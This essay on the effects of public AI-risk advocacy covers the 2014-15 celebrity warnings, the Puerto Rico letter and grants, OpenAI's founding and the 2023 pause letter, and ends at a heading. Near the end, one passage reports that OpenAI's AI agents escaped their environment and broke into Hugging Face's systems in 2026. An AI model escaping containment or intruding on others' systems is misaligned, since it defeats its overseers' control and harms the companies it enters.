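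Armstrong was writing about people who build risky things, not people who warn about them. Warnings also go through later stages, in which editors reject some, opponents attack others, and legislative staff ask experts whether they have merit. By his reasoning, an advocate can be bolder than a virologist. But a drug trial tests for the harm that the drug might do, whereas an editor has no reason to ask whether an op-ed will make another group lose its next meeting in Congress. Editors also like striking claims, so they may reject a mild warning and print an extreme one.

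### When anyone can say no

The same mathematics, with the sign reversed, applies to the opposite mistake of blocking a worthwhile warning. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this mistake with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the rest support. If any one of five advocates can block a warning worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The table compares several rules for five people whose errors are independent.

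| Rule | Chance that a warning worth −1 gets out | Chance that a warning worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| Anyone may publish | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Anyone may publish, but only with an estimate above +0.83 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Anyone may veto | under 0.1% | 58% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 1% |

Requiring everyone to agree before a warning is published is therefore no safer than letting anyone publish, unless wrongly published warnings do more harm than wrongly suppressed ones. A suppressed warning can usually be published later, which is a reason to wait, but a delay of a few months could matter if the labs are moving fast.

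Experiments give mixed evidence on whether requiring unanimity slows groups down. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* found that people bargaining in a laboratory were more likely to reject an offer when everyone had to accept it, which led to more costly delay than under majority rule. Blinder and Morgan's *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* tested groups on a statistical puzzle and a simulated monetary policy decision. Groups did better than individuals on average, and were no slower when they had to be unanimous. Advocates resemble Blinder and Morgan's groups if they are only trying to work out whether a letter will help, but they may behave more like the bargainers if they are also competing for credit and funding.

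No one in the field has a formal veto, but people press one another to hold back, sometimes over mistakes that have little to do with the curse. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote a press release for a protest at OpenAI weeks in advance, and it contained an error. One of the protesters accused her of deceiving people and, by her account, wanted the effective altruism community to set up "mechanisms" against unilateral action. Elmore replied that she had made an unfortunate mistake and tried hard to fix it, and that an employee would check everything she sent out in future. Checking press releases is a better remedy for factual errors than a veto over protests, which would also have stopped protests whose claims were accurate.

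ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on AI, had the more common experience of being advised to keep quiet. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that some of the people the group consulted spoke of "downside risks" and told it to concentrate on current issues. ControlAI went ahead and, in little more than a year, briefed over 150 British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence, of whom 112 backed its campaign. If a single objection had been enough to stop the briefings, they would not have happened. But the figures are the campaign's own, and they count the lawmakers it won over, not any who decided to avoid the subject.

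## What did the first public warnings do, up to 2015?

For more than a decade, people who feared AI extinction wrote mostly for one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in 2000 and published much of his thinking about AI online. He began with technical plans, then from 2006 spent several years blogging about human reasoning and why a superintelligence would not be kind by default. Anyone could read his posts, but he was mainly looking for mathematicians, programmers and donors. According to Transformer, he and his colleagues treated persuading the general public as a distraction.

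Others feared that publicity would start a race to build advanced AI. Nobody can explain why superintelligence would be dangerous without explaining that it would be immensely powerful, and some listeners might remember only the power. Transformer reports that this fear led the field to try to work as quietly as possible, through researchers, executives and policymakers. But the people who most needed to hear the argument, those able to build advanced AI, were also the people best placed to start the race.

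Some mainstream computer scientists had also looked into the subject. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. The New York Times reported the panel's meeting on its front page. Most of the panel doubted that humans would lose control of AI, and news coverage soon faded.

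### A film, a book and three famous men

On 1 May 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published an op-ed in The Independent, a British newspaper, under a headline that began with Hawking's name. The other three were Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

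They argued that no law of physics prevents a machine from computing better than a brain. A machine that surpassed people could improve its own design repeatedly, and might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understood. In the short term, they wrote, AI's effects would depend on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all. They added that people would do more than leave the lights on if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. Yet they asked only for more research, which they said few people outside four nonprofits were doing.

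The op-ed was more coordinated than its readers could have known. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The op-ed named four nonprofits, including the centre and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the argument at book length that summer. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October an audience member asked him about AI at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Musk said it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, suggested national or international oversight, and said "we are summoning the demon". Live Science (2014) reported that he was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat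 her question.

In December the BBC asked Hawking about the new software that helped him communicate. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while people were limited by slow biological evolution. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and thought humans would stay in charge for "a decently long time".

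The following month a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how great a threat superintelligence would be. In his answer, reprinted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Gates said he expected machines to take over many jobs first, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought that a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". According to The Week's *Bill Gates*, Horvitz, who worked in research at the company Gates had founded, had said only days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk.

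Musk, Hawking and Gates were all answering questions, so none of them had a draft to show anyone. Advocates can agree to consult one another before publishing a letter, but that would not have stopped one of these men from answering a question on Reddit.

### How the argument turned into a robot

The op-ed mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, once, in a list of recent achievements that would soon look minor. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* presented Siri as the threat. After Hawking's BBC interview, City AM's *Stephen Hawking* opened with "the robot revolution", although the remarks the BBC quoted were not about robots. The BBC's own report had the subheading "Rise of the robots".

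Press coverage of Gates was no better, although his answer about superintelligence did not mention robots. Silicon UK's *Bill Gates* carried a picture of a robot chase with the caption "Crush, kill, destroy". TechRadar's *Scared of robots* had the caption "Asimo's going to get you", referring to Honda's small walking robot. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* took its title from Musk's remark about a demon.

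When Musk gave $10 million for research in January 2015, The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. An Engadget headline was about keeping AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. That summer the Oxford Martin School, whose researchers were to share in the money, carried a news story on its website headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

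In the films, a military computer becomes self-aware, decides that people are its enemy and sends armed machines to kill them. In the argument made by the op-ed and Bostrom's book, a mistaken goal is enough to make a system dangerous, without consciousness or hatred. The system needs no body if it can write software, move money or persuade people to act for it, and if it waited until nobody could stop it, there would be no long war. Someone who fears armed robots will naturally want to ban them, but that ban, whatever its other merits, would not restrict a company training a dangerous model in a data centre.

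Reporters and the people giving the warnings shared the blame for the confusion. The op-ed began with a Hollywood film, and Musk said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he feared. His demon comparison was a worse choice than it looks, because most people think of a demon as something that wants to hurt them, and Musk's point was about the man with the pentagram, who wrongly believes that he can control what he summons.

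The Future of Life Institute tried to dissociate AI risk from the Terminator scenario in July 2015, when it announced the recipients of grants funded by Musk. Tegmark, its president, said that scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The press release, republished in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, introduced his remark by mentioning that a new Terminator film was opening that week. Some reporters passed on the correction, including Fortune (2015), which wrote that the feared disasters were not "the typical Hollywood fare". But in the same month the institute published another open letter, also signed by Musk and Hawking, that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. People who read only the headlines would have seen the same group say it was not worried about killer robots and then call for a ban on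 them.

### What most of the coverage was like

Several researchers have systematically counted AI coverage and found that most of it was cheerful, so a handful of silly headlines does not show what most readers saw.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined more than three million New York Times articles from a 30-year period. They paid online workers to rate over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, with three workers for each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled from its 1980s level. But the researchers found only 231 mentions of that fear in 30 years, even counting those that only one of the three workers saw. AI coverage began climbing steeply in late 2009, well before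 the celebrities gave their warnings.

Horvitz had taken a public position on the question, but other studies found a similar balance. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), which examined three newspapers and a cable news network, found that most stories presented AI favourably, although stories about Frankenstein's monster or runaway science were one of the two most common types. Opgenhaffen also found more optimism than pessimism in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020.

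Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched American news from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. Only 480 of them, fewer than one in 250, described it in terms of "killer robots". These articles peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, and they mentioned Musk more often than anyone else. The category was mainly about autonomous weapons, and the researchers noted that a campaign against such weapons was especially active in 2015. The search terms ranged from "laws of war" to "existential risk", so the count mixes two debates and is not a record of the celebrity warnings alone.

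The warnings may have had more effect on which questions reporters asked. In *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Jones (2015) studied four newspapers in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and found that recent reporting had turned from what AI already did to whether it would one day exceed human intelligence. Jones wanted more balanced reporting, including more about the technology's setbacks, but the people giving the warnings would have seen the shift as progress.

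### Why AI researchers were annoyed

Many AI researchers thought that famous men were frightening the public about a machine nobody knew how to build. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both were responding to the idea of an evil AI, as in the Terminator films. Bostrom's fear was not about an evil AI, but their point about timing applied to it too.

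They also had reason to worry about the consequences for their own work. Fast and Horvitz observed that public fears about AI can lead to regulation "with potentially serious repercussions". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award for 2015 to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Gates, who had spent their careers building and selling technology.

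Galanos (2019) made a more scholarly version of the complaint in *Exploring expanding expertise*, a study of the "prestigious commentators" of 2014 to 2018. Galanos argued that their knowledge of AI was questionable, however expert they were in other fields, and that their statements had influenced government policy documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union while AI experts were largely missing from the debate. This criticism is fair to Hawking and Musk, but not to Russell, whose textbook many AI researchers had studied as students. The study also suggests that the celebrities' warnings achieved something, since most people who want to influence policy documents never do.

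Experts were less dismissive than Brooks and Ng might suggest. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected AI to become able to do most human jobs this century. In the same survey project, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked each expert to divide 100% among several outcomes of superintelligence. The worst, a catastrophe, received 18% on average, and 8% among the most-cited scientists. *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a post by DaveS7 on the technology site Slashdot, misreported this as 18% of experts believing that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. A typical leading researcher may therefore have thought extinction unlikely and the headlines ridiculous, without thinking the risk was zero.

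### A private meeting and a mild letter

While newspapers were printing pictures of robots, the Future of Life Institute organised a private meeting in Puerto Rico. AI researchers from universities and companies met economists, lawyers and philosophers there from 2 to 5 January 2015. Reporters were not admitted, and nobody could share what another participant had said without permission, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). The organisers did not announce the meeting until it was over. The institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015).

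The open letter that followed was mild. Titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, it asked for research on making AI safe and useful as well as more capable. It warned of "potential pitfalls" but did not mention extinction or superintelligence. It came closest to the argument about control in the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its list of research topics included AI's effects on the economy, law and computer security.

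Many prominent people signed the letter, including Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the three founders of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Horvitz also signed, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has remained one of the best-known sceptics about extinction. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of many AAAI Fellows, by the time AAAI's AI Magazine printed it.

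The letter gave the field the respectability it had lacked, but it never said that superintelligence was a threat to humanity. The organisers had won over sceptics by leaving that claim out. Oren Etzioni, who led a large AI institute in Seattle, signed the letter and, without contradicting himself, published an article in 2016 arguing that experts did not regard superintelligence as such a threat.

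### What the money bought

Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January he pledged $10 million for research, most of it technical (Cambridge centre, 2015). He gave the letter as his reason, saying he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were calling AI safety important. He was already worried and an adviser to the Cambridge centre, so he might have given the money anyway, but the letter let him present it as support for a scientific consensus.

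Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, worth about $7 million in total, or roughly $190,000 each on average. The grants ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million, according to Space Daily. Katja Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that $49,310 would help pay for one part-time researcher. Oxford and Cambridge received one of the largest grants, about £1 million, for a joint research centre on AI policy. Three projects studied how an AI system might learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, received a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, then the society's president, received one to study how a system could recognise when a task was beyond its abilities.

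Musk's pledge also drew in a second funder. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the foundation added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. The foundation described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but it was far from clear that most would. One of its reservations was the same concern behind the quiet strategy, that attention to the field might provoke counterproductive regulation, but on balance it expected grants like this one to make that less likely.

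Some leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out of the competition between rounds, and few of the winners worked on deep learning, the method behind today's models. The foundation suspected that this was because the grants were small, rather than because researchers were avoiding a subject associated with the Terminator. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and a grant that small was barely worth the administrative work for a leading laboratory.

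By the summer of 2015, the field had gained money, new researchers and the goodwill of AAAI's leaders despite ridicule. The ridicule may have put off people who never applied or signed, but nobody counted them. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the public warnings, because the conference depended on private invitations and Tallinn's money. The clearest link is Musk, who read Bostrom's book, took up the cause and paid for the research.

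### Did the warnings help create OpenAI?

Musk also helped found OpenAI in December 2015. People who had feared that publicity would start a race had wanted to avoid this kind of outcome. Transformer states that Bostrom's book partly motivated the company's founding, and the founders' statements support this.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then the head of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In June Altman sent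 Musk a plan for a laboratory in which safety would be a "first-class requirement".

Altman was trying to win over a rich man known to fear AI, so the emails may make him sound more worried than he was. The blog post is better evidence, since he published it three months before that email. He later gave the warnings more credit than the people who issued them wanted. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

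Altman understood the danger of AI as well as its power. He accepted the argument that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he also believed that somebody would build it regardless and that it should not be Google, so he concluded that he should build it himself. A clearer explanation of the risk would not have changed his mind, because he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether anyone could prevent superintelligence from being built. The usual claim that warnings tempted people to build AI by advertising its power is therefore only partly right.

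The unilateralist's curse applies to a warning's readers as well as its authors. Even if thousands of people read a book about the dangers of AI and resolve to be careful, it takes only one with enough money to decide that the safest course is to build advanced AI first. OpenAI's backers announced $1 billion in pledges. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the January letter as a Google researcher, became the new company's research director. Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications, joined in 2016 and later left to co-found Anthropic.

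Somebody would very likely have built large language models even without the warnings. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, before the op-ed, the book or any of the celebrity remarks, and deep learning had been improving quickly since 2012. But OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google was holding back its own chatbots, so without OpenAI the public race would probably have started later. Nobody can say how much later, or whether the leading companies would have cared less about safety.

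Celebrity headlines probably did little to bring the argument to the future builders of AI. It reached them through the specialist books, blogs and meetings that the quiet strategy relied on, so they would have encountered it even without newspaper coverage. Altman cited a book, and later a writer little known to the public. DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran for enthusiasts, four years before Hawking spoke to the BBC.

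### What the quiet strategy saved and what it lost

Discretion worked well with scientists. If the institute had invited reporters to Puerto Rico, or asked its guests to declare that AI might kill everyone, LeCun and Horvitz probably would not have signed anything. Discretion also kept the subject out of party politics. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the mild letter in 2015, became the field's most persuasive public voices in 2023, though both said they changed their minds because of AI's progress.

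The public heard about extinction from a few famous men, often through a joke about robots, and then heard little more until 2023, when the pause letter appeared and Yudkowsky called for AI to be shut down. Transformer blames the field's secrecy for making outsiders suspicious and leaving a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have since filled. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, similarly criticized the field's fondness for fundraising and back-room deals. He pointed out that an outsider cannot easily tell people who seek influence to prevent a disaster from people who just want power.

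A public campaign in 2015 might not have achieved much. The most impressive AI that most people had used was Siri, so it would have been hard to get large numbers of them to protest out of fear of AI. A modest effort to brief legislators might have been more realistic. ControlAI later found many British lawmakers willing to listen, but that was after ChatGPT came out, when lawmakers could try the technology themselves.

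The stronger argument against the quiet strategy is that it let a few people decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. Altman and Musk both believed in 2015 that it might end the human race. They discussed in private emails whether to build it and agreed that they should, while almost nobody else whose life was at stake knew there was anything to discuss.

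## Did the 2023 pause letter help or harm?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute won over sceptics with an open letter that left out superintelligence. Its March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was far bolder. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and every important developer had to take part. If the labs could not agree quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

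During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. Developers could keep improving their existing systems. The Future of Life Institute also asked for AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, labels for AI-generated media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Governments could hardly do all that in six months. In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days after the letter, staff conceded this but hoped that the call for a pause would "help channel the political will".

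The letter's drafters did not use the word "extinction" in the main text. They came closest when they asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Their list of questions also covered propaganda and lost jobs, so someone who worried only about chatbots spreading lies could sign without accepting the argument that AI might take over.

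### A messy launch

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, other experts and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else who signed first heard of it when the institute asked for a signature. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two MIT students, reported that the institute had approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. The letter was well coordinated compared with an op-ed by one person, but the hundreds approached could only sign or decline, not change its demands.

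The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute meant to hold it back until the press was ready. Somebody shared it on social media too early, and pranksters began adding names. The journalist Brandon Gorrell found Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list. Altman's name was especially odd because it made him appear to demand that his own company stop work. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name appeared again after the official launch on 28 March, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that other impostors signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun.

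The institute stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could catch up with the checking, and said it had directly verified the names near the top. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they did not trust any of the list. Publishing unchecked names was an embarrassing mistake for an organisation asking companies to take more care before releasing AI systems, and a working verification system would have prevented it. It probably did little lasting damage, because the most prominent names were real. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page gives a total of 31,810 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec put the number above 50,000 within two months, so the institute may have discarded many names it could not verify.

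Some of the real signatories also backed away. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, said the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right". The institute replied that its signatories did not have to agree with everything.

### The researchers who objected to being cited

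The letter's first citation was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A stochastic parrot is their name for a language model, which strings words together by probability without understanding them. The institute cited the paper as evidence that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Bender objected that she and her colleagues had warned about companies gathering power, models reproducing prejudice, and damage to the environment and to public information, never about AI being too powerful. She was right on this point, because a paper about harm from unintelligent machines is not evidence that intelligent ones are dangerous.

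In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including a way to tell synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed themselves. They also agreed that technology executives should not make decisions about AI for everyone. However, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for what its builders do. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for people AI already affects, such as artists whose work companies have taken and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

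Some critics of the letter went too far in claiming that it addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, had raised concerns about propaganda and asked for legal liability, though it had not mentioned exploited workers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also objected because he expected exaggerated fears to make companies lock down their models, which would make it harder for outsiders to find real faults.

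In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute responded by proposing to use the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure, and to pause any training run above some threshold. It did not specify the threshold, which a government would have needed to enforce a moratorium.

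Some of the criticism concerned the institute's associations. Vice called longtermism "a kind of secular religion", linked the institute to it, and noted that Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of FTX, was another adherent. Bankman-Fried had nothing to do with the letter. Effective altruists had feared this kind of guilt by association. The same story also covered Bengio's reasons for signing.

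The institute could perhaps have kept the critics' support by asking only for audits, disclosure and labels, much as it had attracted LeCun in 2015. But it would again have had to leave out the claim it most wanted people to hear.

### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

Struckman and Kupiec suspected that many signatories did not believe everything they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, some through questionnaires, and spoke with 21 people. They wrote the paper for a university course, let interviewees approve what it said about them, and admitted to "unabashed sampling bias". The roughly three-quarters who did not contribute may have felt differently.

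Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory really expected one. Most participants did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous participant had not read the whole letter.

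They signed because they all thought companies were releasing AI too fast, and they wanted somebody to pay attention. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names at the top to bring publicity. Vardi valued the letter because many technology leaders were saying publicly, for the first time, that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

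When the students asked what worried them, most talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. A few put extinction first, including James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should build more powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

The list of names was therefore good evidence that many experts wanted AI development to slow down, but poor evidence that they feared extinction or even wanted a pause. Vardi and Baeza-Yates both signed, but might well have voted against the demand for a pause. Accepting such people gave the institute a wide coalition that was also easy to embarrass, because any reporter who telephoned a few signatories could find one who disagreed with the text.

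### Attention, and who got to use it

The letter drew a huge amount of news coverage. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, even though the organisers had failed to get a pause. Reporters were already writing about AI because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so much of the coverage would have appeared anyway. The letter probably shifted more of it to whether development should slow down, since reporters now had a specific proposal to ask people about.

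The letter also gave less famous experts a chance to speak publicly. *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists the interviews its researchers gave. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained on BBC radio why he had signed, then appeared on BBC television and spoke to the Irish Times. Shahar Avin discussed the letter on the BBC World Service, and John Burden discussed it on another programme, The World. The interviews were directly connected to the letter because it was their subject, but they show only that broadcasters needed guests, and the same demand gave critics an audience too.

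### Did it lead to hearings in Congress?

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, thought it had helped. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he described the public reaction and added, "You started getting hearings in the Senate." *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense* describes one Senate hearing where the letter came up, an Armed Services Committee session on the military's use of AI. Senator Mike Rounds explained the letter, and the witnesses then discussed it. They included executives from two defence technology companies and the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The people in the room thought a pause would be unwise.

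The hearing that made the news was on 16 May, when Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Marcus was one of the two other witnesses, and Fortune (2023) introduced him as one of the letter's signatories. The institute also had a way to reach the subcommittee, since the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes its memorandum among ten items that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, submitted.

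The hearing would very probably have taken place without the letter. The senators gave other reasons for being there, and none of the three who made opening statements mentioned the letter. Blumenthal opened with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written, and talked about the public's fascination with such tools. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Marcus had also criticised AI for years, so the senators might have invited him anyway.

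In the autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Tegmark and 22 other experts to a private forum on AI. The Washington Examiner identified Tegmark by the letter in its headline, *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. The institute had already worked on AI policy for years, but few senators would have known Tegmark's name, and the publicity from the letter must have helped.

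### Brussels and the British summit

The best evidence that the letter influenced lawmakers is a joint statement about it that twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) published in April 2023. They came from several rival parties and included the two leading negotiators of the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on AI. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to add rules to the Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They asked the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI.

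Campaigners hope that a radical proposal will lead to a moderate response, and this is close to that. The twelve did not ask for a moratorium, but offered something milder that they had the power to deliver. But they were already negotiating the Act, and they wrote that rapid progress and public access to powerful AI had prompted them to reconsider it. The letter gave them an occasion to announce new rules and may have made those rules easier to defend, but even without it, ChatGPT might have led them to the same rules a little later.

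The institute also claimed that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge governments to act. That was a smaller gain, because UNESCO was promoting ethical principles it already had.

The connection with Britain's summit of November 2023 is weaker. The twelve Europeans had called for a summit but addressed Brussels and Washington, not London. By the time Britain announced the meeting in June, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, which gave the government a more immediate reason to act. Aguirre told Axios in September that the British process was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI development. He also pointed to China, where companies needed official approval to release chatbots, as proof that governments could delay AI if they wanted to.

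At the summit, 28 countries promised to cooperate on safe AI. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written for the letter's first anniversary, lists that promise alongside the AI Act and a Biden order directing developers to share safety test results with the US government. Aguirre does not try to show that the letter caused any of them, which would be hard because by then ministers had heard warnings about AI from many other people, including the executives building it.

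### What did the organisers expect?

Tegmark told Semafor in September 2023 that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He had wanted the letter to make people feel safe asking whether development should slow down, because many were afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He was delighted with how well it had done this. But in another interview that month, which AIPressRoom reprinted, he said that the companies were still going "full steam ahead" and that America had no meaningful regulation.

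Tegmark had an obvious motive to say he had wanted something else once the labs had failed to pause, but he had said much the same in April, when China Daily (2023) quoted him as saying that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. That was only a few weeks after the launch, too early to know whether the labs would pause. His account is a little harder to reconcile with the institute's answers of 31 March, in which it said its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and work out how to proceed safely. But people can hope for a pause without expecting one, as most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did.

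People who organise petitions often ask for more than they expect to get. This tactic is riskier for people whose main message is that the public should take their warnings literally. If readers learn that the organisers of an urgent demand never expected anyone to meet it, they may wonder how literally to take the next demand.

### The demand that nobody met

No lab paused in response to the letter. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause, according to Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. Altman testified in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He was describing his company's schedule, though, and neither promised to keep to it nor let anyone check. Senator Cory Booker told the same hearing that nobody could enforce a pause. "Forgive me for being skeptical,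 nobody's pausing," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*. A year after the letter, Aguirre thought the companies had, if anything, sped up.

In 2025 Futurism said the letter, which had 31,810 signatures, had done "pretty much" nothing, because OpenAI had gone on to release GPT-5. Futurism's judgement is fair as far as the pause is concerned, but it overlooked the Europeans. OpenAI did stop some of its work in August 2026, but in response to an accident rather than the letter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development because its AI agents had escaped from their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

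The letter may also have reduced developers' goodwill towards the field. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its organisers had been "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the people whose cooperation they needed. Hoffman had a stake in the matter, because a pause would have hurt companies like his. He was right that publicly accusing people of recklessness can offend them. But the heads of the three leading labs signed the statement on extinction two months later, so any offence they took did not stop them from endorsing the central worry.

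### Elon Musk's name

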